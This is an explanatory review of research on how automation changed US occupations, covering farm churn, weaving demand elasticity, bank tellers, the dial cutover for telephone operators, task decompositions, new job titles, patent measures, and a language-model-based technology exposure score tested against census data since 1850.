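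Counting occupations gives farmers and elevator operators equal weight, whereas churn weights each occupation by its number of workers. The complete loss of elevator operators after 1950 added about 0.16 percentage points to churn. The decline of farming between 1940 and 1970 added about 80 times as much, although no farming occupation had to disappear for that to happen.

The number of farmers grew by 11 percent between 1900 and 1920, but they still added to churn because their share of the workforce fell from about 20 to 15 percent. Atkinson and Wu therefore calculate a second index, which counts a shrinking occupation only if its number of jobs falls. The two indexes correlate closely (0.92 on the 1950 list), but the second is much lower for the nineteenth century, when few occupations lost jobs in absolute terms.

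Atkinson and Wu find that farming produced about a third of all churn in the first decade of the twentieth century, but less than 3 percent since the 1970s. Churn fell partly because few farm jobs remained to lose, so low churn since 1990 is weak evidence that newer technologies have less power to displace workers.

Machines caused these losses by taking over only some of a farmer's tasks. Steam power raised productivity in threshing more than a hundredfold, but somebody still had to choose the crops and look after the animals. Each farm needed fewer workers, and the country needed fewer farms to produce the food it wanted. The number of farmers in the United States fell 80 percent in the 50 years to 1970, but there were still 1.3 million of them, about 13 times the number of elevator operators at their peak.

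## Why some automated occupations grew and others shrank

Machines took over much of the work in both farming and weaving, yet the number of US farmers fell steeply while the number of weavers kept growing into the 1920s. Employment after partial automation depends on how much labor the machines save per unit of output, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and whether work moves between occupations. An exposure score partly reflects the first factor but doesn't measure the other two.

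### How demand can offset saved labor

As with the bookkeeping clerks, halving the labor needed to make each unit raises employment only if sales more than double. Suppose 100 weavers make 1,000 bolts of cloth a week, and a new loom lets each weaver make 20 bolts instead of 10. The price also halves. The mill then needs 125 weavers if customers buy 2,500 bolts a week, but only 75 if they buy 1,500.

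Economists measure the customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε is constant and the price falls in line with labor per unit, then

new employment ÷ old employment = a^(ε − 1)

where a is the new output per worker divided by the old. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the weaving example a is 2, and ε is about 1.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

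Prices usually fall by less than this, because labor is only one of the costs. If weavers' wages make up 30 percent of the price of cloth, halving the labor cuts the price by only 15 percent. Sales would then double only if ε were about 4.3. Automation is therefore more likely to shrink an occupation whose wages are a small part of the price, unless demand is growing for other reasons.

According to Bessen, machines automated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Each yard took one-fiftieth of the labor, so output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Bessen credits highly elastic demand for cheap cloth. A larger population must also have bought more cloth, so the growth in output overstates the response to price.

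As people came to own about as much cloth as they wanted, weavers' employment levelled off and then fell as the machinery continued to improve. The elasticity of demand that protects an occupation can decline over time, so a researcher who estimated it from nineteenth-century data would have forecast mid-twentieth-century employment poorly.

### When one occupation takes another's work

Before the 1980s, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who produced a pasted-up version. The designer marked changes on that version and sent it back. Desktop publishing software automated some of the typesetting and helped designers compose and revise pages themselves more quickly. Bessen reports that employment fell for typesetters and rose for graphic designers, though he gives no counts for either.

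His model of such cases adds a second elasticity, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one occupation's work with another's when their relative costs change. Let S be the automated occupation's share of the wage bill. With wages held constant, a 1 percent rise in that occupation's productivity changes employment by these percentages:

automated occupation: σ − 1 + S(ε − σ)

each other occupation: S(ε − σ)

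Bessen's published formulas divide the S term by ε because they leave out the extra output that comes from new hiring. The formulas above include that output. Both versions give the same result for whether the other occupations gain or lose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers earn 30 percent of a publisher's wage bill, the elasticity of substitution between designers and typesetters (σ) is 2, and the price elasticity of demand for the publisher's output (ε) is 0.5. A 1 percent rise in designers' productivity then raises their employment by 0.55 percent and lowers typesetters' employment by 0.45 percent. Customers buy only slightly more at the lower price, so the publisher needs less labor overall, but designers' employment still rises because they take over some of the typesetters' work.

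Someone scoring occupations in 1980 could reasonably have rated both designers and typesetters as exposed to page-layout software. As a forecast of decline, that rating would have been correct only for typesetters. To distinguish the two, the scorer would have had to guess which occupation would end up using the software.

### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the best-known example of an occupation that grew despite automation. ATMs took over much of tellers' cash handling, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened many more of them. Bessen found that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2.0 percent a year since 2000, faster than the labor force. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010.

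Bessen's data end in the mid-2010s, and the number of tellers has since fallen substantially. The table gives BLS's estimates of the number of teller jobs and its projected change over the following decade. The 2010 figures come from an archived edition of *Tellers*, BLS's guide to the occupation, and the 2025 figures come from the current edition. The 2016 job count is calculated from BLS's projection at the time, which was a loss of 41,800 jobs, or 8.3 percent.

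| Year | Teller jobs | Projected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 560,000 | +1% |
| 2016 | about 504,000 | −8.3% |
| 2025 | 339,200 | −13% |

Teller jobs fell by 39 percent between 2010 and 2025. The loss since 2016 is already about four times what BLS expected for the whole decade to 2026. These figures count all jobs, including part-time ones, while Bessen's count full-time equivalents, so the two are not exactly comparable. But the difference in counting could not explain a fall this large.

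Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that teller jobs survived when ATMs took over some of tellers' tasks, but declined when customers stopped needing branches. Fortune (2026) quotes his general conclusion: "It is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers." The magazine dates the fall in teller jobs to the early 2000s, which is too early, since Bessen's data show the jobs were still growing then and the iPhone didn't go on sale until 2007.

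Oks is probably right about the main cause, but his general rule is too strong. BLS attributes the decline in branches to online banking and mobile check deposits. It also expects fewer tellers in each remaining branch, because video kiosks let one teller serve several locations and newer ATMs issue debit cards and detect counterfeit money. The kiosks and ATMs are ordinary task automation, as was the machinery that replaced elevator operators.

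The teller example still shows that an occupation can grow for decades while machines take over one of its central tasks, but it no longer supports the idea that tellers were safe. The ATM's effect is also hard to isolate during the period of growth because, according to Bessen, deregulation contributed to a surge in bank employment from the 1970s to the early 1980s.

### Computer use and job growth since 1980

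Single cases like these can support either side, so Bessen also looked for a general pattern across 317 occupations from 1980 to 2013. He measured automation by the share of workers who told a government survey that they used a computer at work, which averaged 42 percent. An occupation with average computer use grew about 1.1 percent a year faster than one with none, or about 1.7 percent faster after he adjusted for how easily employers could move the work abroad.

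These estimates leave out any work that computer users took from other occupations. When Bessen added the computer use of other workers in the same industry, he found that occupations grew more slowly where those workers used computers more. At average computer use, the highest of his three estimates of the combined effect was a gain of 0.45 percent a year. The other two were 0.11 and 0.13 percent, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the lower of these allows for a net loss of no more than about 0.3 percent a year, so the results are better evidence against large overall job losses than for a gain.

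Computer use was associated with an employment loss of 0.43 percent a year in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations but with gains in better-paid ones, a difference that does not show in the average. Few low-paid workers used computers, and some of their work probably went to people who did.

Bessen describes his analysis as "not strictly causal". He found that computer use in one decade predicted job growth in the next, but job growth did not predict later computer use. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that job growth led to more computer use, but a third factor could still have caused both. Computer use ranged from 17 percent of workers in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations to 70 percent in the highest-paid quarter, so anything else that favored well-paid work after 1980 could produce a similar result.

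Another of Bessen's checks makes it harder to accept that computer use caused the job growth. Growth was correlated with the level of computer use in an occupation, but not with increases in it. His explanation is that people who already use computers keep benefiting from new software. Occupations with many computer users might also have grown faster anyway, because they were different to begin with.

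The sample also favors occupations that survived, because Bessen dropped 24 that did not appear in every census year. Those 24 made up less than 3 percent of the sample, so they could hardly change the total, but any occupation that computers had eliminated would be among them. Computer use is a weak predictor of growth. Together with the ease of moving work abroad, it explains only about 9 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

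### Telephone operators and the dial

Telephone operators provide much better evidence of cause and effect, because the same machine reached different cities in different years. In 1920, operators connected local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. They made up about 2 percent of all working women in the United States and 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women. Their main employer was AT&T, then the dominant telephone company. Dial telephones and mechanical switches let callers connect local calls themselves, and AT&T's engineers expected the new system to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent.

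Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not begin recommending it to its local companies until 1917, and its last telephones switched to dial in 1978. In a companion paper, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that call switching affected nearly every other activity in the business, so AT&T had to adapt the firm and the technology to each other before automating. The machines were also profitable only in larger markets until they improved. As with elevator operators, a high exposure score would have come decades before most of the job losses.

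Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated each city's first "cutover" to dial from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover by 1940. They compared changes in cities that had switched with changes in cities of similar size that still had manual service.

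The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Population was the best predictor of a switch, so the comparisons allow for different trends in larger and smaller cities. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar trends in the cities that switched and the cities they were compared with.

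After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The fall was immediate and lasting. The operators who stayed to handle long-distance calls, information and emergencies tended to be older and more experienced.

### What happened to the operators

To learn what happened to individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart. Researchers usually link people by name, birthplace and year of birth, which fails for women who changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants had attached census records to their relatives. This let them follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

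The women traced through family trees are fewer than a fifth of the original group of operators, and women with descendants interested in genealogy may not be typical. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women the trees underrepresented. They also matched operators with other working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighborhood, then checked whether the two groups diverged more in cities that had switched to dial.

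Ten years later, operators who had lived through a cutover were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators than they would otherwise have been, a drop of roughly a third. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Women who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working, which accounts for more than half of those in that age group who lost operator jobs.

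Those who kept working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Typical pay in their new occupations was about 5 percent lower than it would have been without the cutover. This figure uses women's median earnings in each occupation in 1940, so it misses any change in what a woman earned relative to others in the same job.

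Few of the telephone operators moved into related work. A cutover raised their chance of having another job in the telephone industry by only about 1 percentage point, and it barely changed their chance of operating a switchboard for another kind of employer, such as a hotel.

Most operators did not stay for ten years anyway, which is why these effects may look small beside a fall of 50 to 80 percent in the number of young operators. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to AT&T's internal records. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring two years before its cutover would have lost 64 percent of its staff without dismissing anyone. Many of the jobs that disappeared would later have gone to younger women.

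### What happened to the next generation

Young women who reached working age after a cutover did about as well at finding jobs as those before them. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the share of all young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share working in any job rose by 0.03 points. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, and its 95 percent confidence interval, from about −0.8 to +0.9, does not quite exclude a loss as large as the loss of operator jobs.

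The pattern across occupations makes full replacement more believable. The table shows how cutovers changed the percentage of working women in this group who held each kind of job.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlor workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
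| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Some of the older group moved into secretarial jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. Most of the younger group moved into restaurant jobs, which paid less, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

AT&T usually raised its rates after a cutover, citing the cost of the new equipment, so cheaper telephone calls do not explain the recovery. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that young women had pushed other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work, or that wages had fallen, although their wage data could not rule out changes of 10 percent in either direction.

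One explanation for the growth is that employers in other industries found new uses for the available workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For instance, a doctor's office might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. The evidence is less complete for restaurant work, which did not spread into new industries in the same way.

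The recovery also depended on the local economy. In the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after cutovers. The group had an advantage in finding other work, because AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940 and young white women had a wider choice of jobs than many other women.

### Testing scores on occupations and on workers

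National counts of telephone operators show almost none of this. The census occupation code covers operators at telephone companies and those at private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices. In the census totals that Feigenbaum and Gross report, the two groups together grew from about 140,000 in 1920 to 205,000 in 1930, then fell to 194,000 in 1940. The occupation was 38 percent larger in 1940 than in 1920, even though AT&T had moved 60 percent of its telephones to dial.

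Suppose an analyst in 1920 had given telephone operators a very high exposure score. The score would have failed as a forecast of the occupation's size in 1940 and of the employment rate of young women entering the labor market. It would have succeeded as a forecast of whether operators in cutover cities still had their jobs ten years later. All three results are consistent with the same machine having eliminated most local switching work wherever companies installed it.

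Researchers testing exposure scores therefore have to define the outcome as precisely as the occupation. Counts from successive censuses can show whether an occupation grew, but not whether its workers kept their jobs, because the second census may have counted different people. To find that out, researchers need records that follow individuals, including those who left the occupation or stopped working. To learn about later entrants, they have to track a whole age group, including people who never joined the occupation.

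## Measuring how surviving occupations changed

Head counts do not show how an occupation's tasks have changed, so researchers have to combine them with records of what workers in each occupation did. The main US sources are official job descriptions, job advertisements, surveys of workers, and the index of job titles that Census Bureau staff use for coding. The series that economists have built from these sources start in 1930 or later, so they cannot show how telephone operators' work changed in the 1920s.

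### Splitting a change in tasks into its parts

Suppose routine tasks take up less of the country's working time than they once did. Workers may have left the routine occupations, or the occupations themselves may have become less routine. A shift-share decomposition separates the two. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, write it as

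ΔA = Σ Wₒ ΔAₒ + Σ Aₒ ΔWₒ + Σ ΔAₒ ΔWₒ

Here Aₒ is the starting level of an attribute in occupation o, such as the percentage of time spent on routine tasks, and Wₒ is the occupation's starting share of the workforce. Δ is the change by the end date. The three sums are the change within occupations, the movement of workers between them, and an interaction between the two.

For example, suppose clerks and salespeople each make up half the workforce. Clerks spend 80 percent of their time on routine tasks and salespeople spend 20 percent, so the average is 50. Ten years later, clerks are down to 40 percent of the workforce and spend only 60 percent of their time on routine tasks. Salespeople work as before. The average is now 36, a fall of 14 points:

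within: 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 0 = −10

between: 80 × (−0.1) + 20 × 0.1 = −6

interaction: (−20) × (−0.1) + 0 × 0.1 = +2

The interaction is positive because the "between" sum counts everyone who left clerical work as leaving a job that was 80 percent routine, even though clerks' jobs were only 60 percent routine by the end.

An analyst with two censuses but a single set of job descriptions would find only the 6 points. Analysts who apply today's O*NET descriptions to older head counts are usually in this position.

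The split also depends on how finely the list divides occupations. If the census had put clerks and salespeople under one code, the whole 14-point fall would have counted as change "within" an occupation. Results from a list of 300 occupations are therefore not comparable with results from a list of 20.

### Evidence from job advertisements

*The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) uses the text of about 4.2 million job ads published in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* between 1960 and 2000. Software picked out the job ads from scanned pages and matched each job title to a modern occupation code. For example, it classified an "rn coordinator" as a registered nurse. The researchers then counted words they associated with different kinds of task.

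Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.01 per thousand in the early 1960s to 0.57 in the late 1990s. Words for interactive tasks, such as dealing with customers, rose from 3.36 to 5.83. Changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine tasks as movement between occupations.

Leaving out changes within occupations can also distort other findings. Between 1960 and 2000, the earnings gap between men at the 90th percentile and men at the 10th widened by 42 log points, or about 52 percent. In one analysis, Atalay and colleagues attributed 23 of those log points to changes in occupations' tasks. When they held each occupation's tasks fixed, the figure fell to 4.

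The ads show what employers wanted from new recruits, which may differ from what existing staff did. Atalay and colleagues checked that the mix of occupations in the ads resembled the mix in the census, and that the education employers asked for was reasonably close to what workers had. These checks reduce the concern that three big-city newspapers are a poor sample. They are less useful for ruling out changes in how employers write ads, since a firm can start asking for "team players" without changing the job.

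The same researchers later enlarged their collection to about 8.7 million ads. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2020), they say that sources that cannot track changes within occupations miss a large share of the change in tasks.

### Evidence from workers' own reports

Freeman and colleagues used O*NET's surveys of workers about their jobs, which usually cover 20 to 40 people per occupation. They compared answers from 2003–2008 with those from 2013–2018, and treated these as measurements for 2005 and 2015. Their 371 occupations covered about 60 percent of employment. The table gives four of their results, as percentages of workers and changes in percentage points. Some rows do not add up because of rounding.

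| What workers reported | 2005 | 2015 | Within | Between | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated job | 17.4 | 14.3 | −2.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Repetitive motions for over half the time | 47.9 | 48.7 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Freedom to make decisions | 71.5 | 66.8 | −4.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Work with a group or team | 74.2 | 79.8 | +5.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

Change within occupations was larger than movement between them for all 17 attributes that the researchers singled out, and for 222 of the 244 questions they analyzed. For example, workers moved away from repetitive occupations, but repetitive work still increased slightly overall because the remaining jobs became more repetitive.

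The result for automation is less secure than it appears in the table, which counts only people who gave one of the top two answers on a five-point scale. In an online appendix, Freeman and colleagues repeated the calculation for some attributes using average answers. The average for automation then fell by 0.027 points within occupations and by 0.024 through movement between them, a nearly even split.

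The drop in reported automation is also odd because, in the main results, computer knowledge rose in importance more than any other kind of knowledge over the same decade. Workers may have stopped thinking of familiar software as automation.

The choice of decade, 2005 to 2015, favored change within occupations because it fell between 1990 and 2017, when Deming and colleagues found the least movement between occupation groups since 1880. Only about 8 percent of workers would have had to change occupation in 2015 to restore the 2005 mix. The same calculation for 1940–1970, when many people were leaving farms, might well attribute more of the change to movement between occupations.

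Freeman and colleagues also checked whether the attributes of jobs in 2005 predicted which occupations would grow. The degree of automation explained less than 1 percent of the variation in later changes in employment share, and no attribute had a correlation of 0.20 or more with those changes. This is discouraging for forecasting employment from job descriptions, though the test was hard for small occupations. If an occupation with 0.01 percent of the workforce lost half its workers, its share would fall by only 0.005 percentage points.

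### Comparing old and new job descriptions

The Department of Labor described the duties of thousands of jobs in its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compared the 1977 edition with recent O*NET descriptions. For each task in one source, they used software to find the task with the closest meaning in the other. They counted old tasks without a close match as removed and new tasks without one as added.

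Routine tasks fell from 50 percent to 32 percent of all tasks. They made up 65 percent of the tasks removed, while abstract tasks such as analysis made up 76 percent of those added. Proofreaders, for example, still had to correct errors but no longer had to place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board.

Autor and Thompson argue that it matters which tasks an occupation loses, as well as how many. When machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and it should pay better. Pay should fall if machines take over the hard tasks instead, because more people can then do the job. By their measure, removing every routine task would have greatly raised the expertise needed for accounting clerks' work and greatly lowered it for payroll clerks' work. The two occupations had similar pay in 1980, and a score of average exposure to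 office software could easily have rated them alike.

Among about 300 occupations, those whose tasks came to require more expertise tended to have faster wage growth and slower employment growth between 1980 and 2018. However, the change in expertise explained only about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth within broad occupational groups.

Job descriptions are often out of date. Each annual O*NET release has new information for roughly 100 occupations and repeats older ratings for the other 800 or so. A researcher who compared two successive releases would see no change in most occupations, because nobody had surveyed them again. The 1991 edition of the older dictionary also did not update every occupation. Comparing the dictionary with O*NET avoids this problem but may exaggerate change. Different people wrote the two sources in different styles, so a task that workers never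 stopped doing could look like one task removed and another added.

### Counting new job titles

Census Bureau staff code people's written answers using an index of about 35,000 job titles, each assigned to one of the few hundred occupations in the published lists. When coders repeatedly find a title that does not fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

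In the 2024 version of *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index to find titles added between 1940 and 2018. They estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs under these titles, including 74 percent of professionals and 46 percent of production workers. Before 1980, most new work was in much the same occupations as existing work, including production and clerical jobs. After 1980, it appeared mainly in well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

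The 60 percent figure is an indirect estimate, because the public census files do not give workers' exact titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, the researchers assumed that 5 percent of its workers held them. But a new title may have few holders for years, while an established one such as "cashier" has millions.

The same four researchers have since counted workers in new job titles directly, using confidential written answers from the American Community Survey. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) matched each answer to the closest title in the index and found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. The older method would have given a figure of about one in three.

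This makes it doubtful that most people now work under titles added since 1940. That would require more than 30 percent of workers to hold titles added in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, a far larger share than hold titles added in the five decades since. The direct count is still the better guide, though it may be somewhat low because the researchers treated weak matches to new titles as existing work.

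Some new titles may also be new names for old work. The researchers removed the obvious cases by hand, such as "Software applications developer", because "Software developer" was already in the index. Work that existed long before it had a title is harder to deal with. Restaurants employed people to choose and serve wine well before 2010, and the Wright brothers called themselves inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, four decades before airplane designers had a title. The date of a new title therefore shows when a specialty became common, which can be much later than when it began.

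Pay differences offer some evidence that new job titles reflect new kinds of work. People with new titles earned about 1.8 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The difference was 3.8 percent for titles linked to technology and 1.0 percent for the rest. Relabeling existing work would be unlikely to produce such a gap, although more capable workers may also move into new specialties sooner.

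The index cannot show what disappeared, because the bureau does not systematically delete old titles. Its staff also added few titles in some decades, including 2000–2010, so a low count of new titles may reflect the bureau's priorities.

### Innovations that add work and innovations that replace it

Autor and colleagues call an innovation augmenting if it improves or extends what an occupation produces, and automating if it replaces the labor used to produce it. They measured both kinds using the text of US patents issued since 1920.

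The researchers identified augmenting patents by comparing each patent with the job titles in the census index, which indicate what workers provide, and automating patents by comparing each patent with the task descriptions in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. They used software to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects the meanings of its words, then measured how close the lists were. They kept the closest 15 percent of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

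A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, matched the occupation that includes nail technicians, so it counted as augmenting. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers, so it counted as automating. The same patent can augment one occupation and automate another.

Occupations with more automation also tended to have more augmentation. The correlation between the two measures was 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018. But between 1940 and 1980, elevator operators, telegraph operators and typesetters had high automation relative to augmentation, while bookkeepers had somewhat higher augmentation.

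New job titles appeared about 2 percent faster over a decade in occupations with 10 percent more augmenting patents. After the researchers controlled for augmentation, automating patents had no clear relationship with new titles.

Demand also produced new titles. Fewer appeared in occupations that faced Chinese import competition after 1990, and more appeared in those where an aging population was likely to raise spending. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, counties where the government built large factories during the Second World War had a higher share of workers in new titles than similar counties by 1950, but not in 1940.

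For employment, Autor and colleagues compared occupations within the same industry. Growing occupations might attract more inventors, which would make patents look like a cause of growth when they were a result. The researchers therefore used only the variation in patents that they could trace to breakthroughs about 20 years earlier. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if it differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. The table converts their estimates into the effect of doubling an occupation's patents of each kind, in approximate percentage points of employment growth per decade.

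| Period | Twice the augmenting patents | Twice the automating patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–2018 | +2.5 | −2.9 |
| 1940–1980 | +3.6 | −1.9 |
| 1980–2018 | +1.9 | −3.5 |

The estimate of −1.9 for automation before 1980 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since then, automation seems to have become more damaging to employment and augmentation less helpful, but the researchers consider their measures too new to be conclusive.

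These results suggest one reason why exposure scores forecast employment poorly. An occupation with twice as many patents of both kinds would have grown only about 0.4 points more slowly per decade, because the two effects nearly cancel. A score that measures how closely a technology relates to an occupation, without separating the two kinds, would miss most of both effects. The two kinds are harder to separate in advance than afterwards. The researchers counted patents issued during the same four decades as the employment changes, so their results explain past growth but are not a forecast.

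### When a reshaped occupation becomes a different one

Researchers have not agreed on how much an occupation must change before it counts as a different one. Suppose an occupation replaces a fifth of its tasks every decade, and old and new tasks are equally likely to be replaced. After three decades, 51 percent of the original tasks remain, and after four, 41 percent. An analyst who requires half the original tasks to survive would report that the occupation disappeared in the fourth decade, even though its tasks changed at the same rate as before and workers may not have lost their jobs. With a threshold of one-third, it would last until the fifth decade.

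The choice of threshold could therefore change any count of disappearances, and an analyst who chose the threshold after seeing the exposure scores could make the scores look better or worse. Fixing the threshold beforehand is safer, as is using the share of tasks replaced as the outcome, which requires no threshold.

That share gives every task equal weight. A bookkeeper who no longer does 7 of 28 tasks has lost a quarter of them, but those 7 may have filled most of the working week. The old job descriptions do not give the hours each task took.

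## Testing a technology exposure score on census data since 1850

The first *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* dates from 1939, so researchers need another source for the tasks workers did in 1850 or 1900. Schmidt and colleagues had a language model list the tasks. They compared the lists with the text of US patents, scored each occupation's exposure to each decade's new technology, and checked the scores against census employment from 1850 to 2020.

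In the census data, more exposed occupations grew more slowly on average through most of the twentieth century, but the link is far too weak to predict which occupations will shrink. When two occupations differ by one standard deviation in mean exposure, the more exposed one grows more slowly only about 55 percent of the time.

### How the researchers scored tasks

The technology side of the score comes from about 12 million US patents issued between 1836 and 2024. The quality of the digitized text varies a lot, so the researchers had a language model summarize each patent. The summaries covered what the invention did, what was new about it, how producers could use it at the time and which industries were likely to want it.

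To list the tasks, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that can search the web. They asked it what people in each census occupation did in each decade from 1850 to 2010, except 1890, for which they had no individual records. This produced 84,393 task entries, or about 14 per occupation in each decade. The entries for steelworkers in 1910, for example, include unloading iron ore and coke from railcars and working the hoists that fed the blast furnace.

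A list of tasks from a model trained on modern text may reflect hindsight. If most modern writing about telephone operators concerns the switches that replaced them, the list may overrepresent the tasks that the switches took over. The score would then look more predictive than any score people could have made at the time. The sources the model gave for firemen in 1940 include that year's annual report from the city of Dayton, but also Wikipedia and a website for government job vacancies.

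The researchers compared the lists with the official job descriptions of 1939, 1977 and 2010. Each list was usually much closer to the description of its own occupation than to that of a randomly chosen one. This is a weak test, and there are no official descriptions for checking the lists from earlier decades. The 2010 lists matched O*NET so closely that the researchers think the model had found O*NET in its search.

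Two economists suggested further checks when the researchers presented the work at the Brookings Institution, which published it. Katharine Abraham proposed telling the model to ignore the official descriptions and checking whether its output still matched them. Dimitris Papanikolaou, one of the researchers, replied that the model did not always follow instructions and that it was hard to know which sources it had used. William Kerr proposed asking people or other models which of an occupation's supposed tasks in 1880 looked most out of place. Either check would help most with the nineteenth century, where hindsight is hardest to detect.

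To match patents with tasks, the researchers used software to measure how similar the texts were in meaning, much as Autor and colleagues did with patents and job titles. A task counted as exposed to a patent if their similarity was above the 95th percentile, meaning that it was in the top 5 percent of all pairs. They set this cutoff separately for each decade and adjusted for changes in language from year to year. A task's exposure is then

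eⱼ = number of patents that match task j ÷ number of all patents

where both numbers cover the patents issued over the following ten or twenty years. If 50,000 of 500,000 patents match a task, its exposure is 0.1.

Roughly 5 percent of pairs pass the cutoff in every period, so the score measures the direction of invention, not its amount. If inventors became twice as productive in every field at once, no occupation's score would change.

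Many of the matches make sense. Automatic telephone exchanges matched telephone operators, washing machines matched laundresses, and the refrigerator matched dealers in ice. Others are less convincing. A patent for part of a cotton-picking machine matched textile weavers, perhaps because it contains the word "spindle", although the machine did the work of field workers. A calculating machine matched accountants' task of preparing financial statements, but the researchers note that such a machine could help accountants instead of replacing them.

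Text matching can also miss a threat from a different product, such as the telephone for telegraph operators. Kerr gives the example of coal miners, whose jobs depend heavily on progress in solar panels and batteries.

### Combining tasks into an occupation's score

If an occupation has n tasks, its two scores are

mean exposure = (1/n) Σ eⱼ

exposure concentration = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − mean exposure)²

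The researchers use both because the two have opposite effects in their economic model. Higher mean exposure reduces employment if the labor that machines save outweighs the extra demand that lower costs bring. In the model, this happens when firms can substitute machines for labor within a task more easily than they can substitute one occupation's output for another's.

In the model, concentration raises employment because workers can move their time to tasks that machines do not affect. The researchers give the example of a tool that fills in an academic economist's expense reports, which leaves the economist more time for research. They contrast this with the automatic telephone exchange, which left operators with little else to do on local calls.

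The formulas give every task equal weight. Christina Patterson, an economist who commented on the paper, objected that the language model produces 10 to 15 tasks for almost any occupation, so a tollbooth operator has about as many as a dentist. When she prompted a model for the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator, it listed 12, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. She considers many of these to be parts of one core task, connecting calls.

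How the list divides the work can change the score a great deal. Suppose the automatic exchange takes over 10 of 12 listed tasks, each scored 1, and the other two score 0. Mean exposure is 0.83 and concentration is 0.14. If the same worker's job were listed as four tasks, and only connecting calls scored 1, the same machine would give a mean exposure of 0.25 and a concentration of 0.19.

Lawrence Schmidt replied that splitting tasks may roughly weight them, since important work tends to appear more often in a detailed list. His point holds in this case, because the model's answer to Patterson put connecting and monitoring calls at about 80 percent of the job, which makes 0.83 a better figure than 0.25. Papanikolaou added that the team had found similar results with O*NET's task weights in separate research. That is reassuring about recent occupations, but O*NET has no weights for 1880.

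### How exposure relates to employment

The researchers counted employed people aged 15 to 75 in each occupation. They used OCC1950 or a shortened version of it for most comparisons, and a 1990-based list for those starting in 1980 or later. They then estimated

log(N at end ÷ N at start) = β × mean exposure + γ × concentration + controls + error

where N is the number of workers in the occupation. The controls always include an effect for each decade, which removes any change common to all occupations. Some versions also control for the occupation's initial share of employment and its growth over the previous decade.

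The table gives the main estimates from 3,212 ten-year changes and 3,166 twenty-year changes. Estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages when small. An estimate of −13.2 means employment ends up about 12 percent lower, relative to other occupations.

| One standard deviation more of | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure, at equal concentration | −13.2 | −21.2 |
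| Concentration, at equal mean exposure | +6.5 | +8.9 |
| Mean exposure, ignoring concentration | −7.9 | −13.9 |

Depending on the controls, the ten-year effect of mean exposure ranges from about −11 to −13 points, and the effect of concentration ranges from about +6 to +7 points. Leaving out concentration shrinks the effect of mean exposure to between −6 and −8 points.

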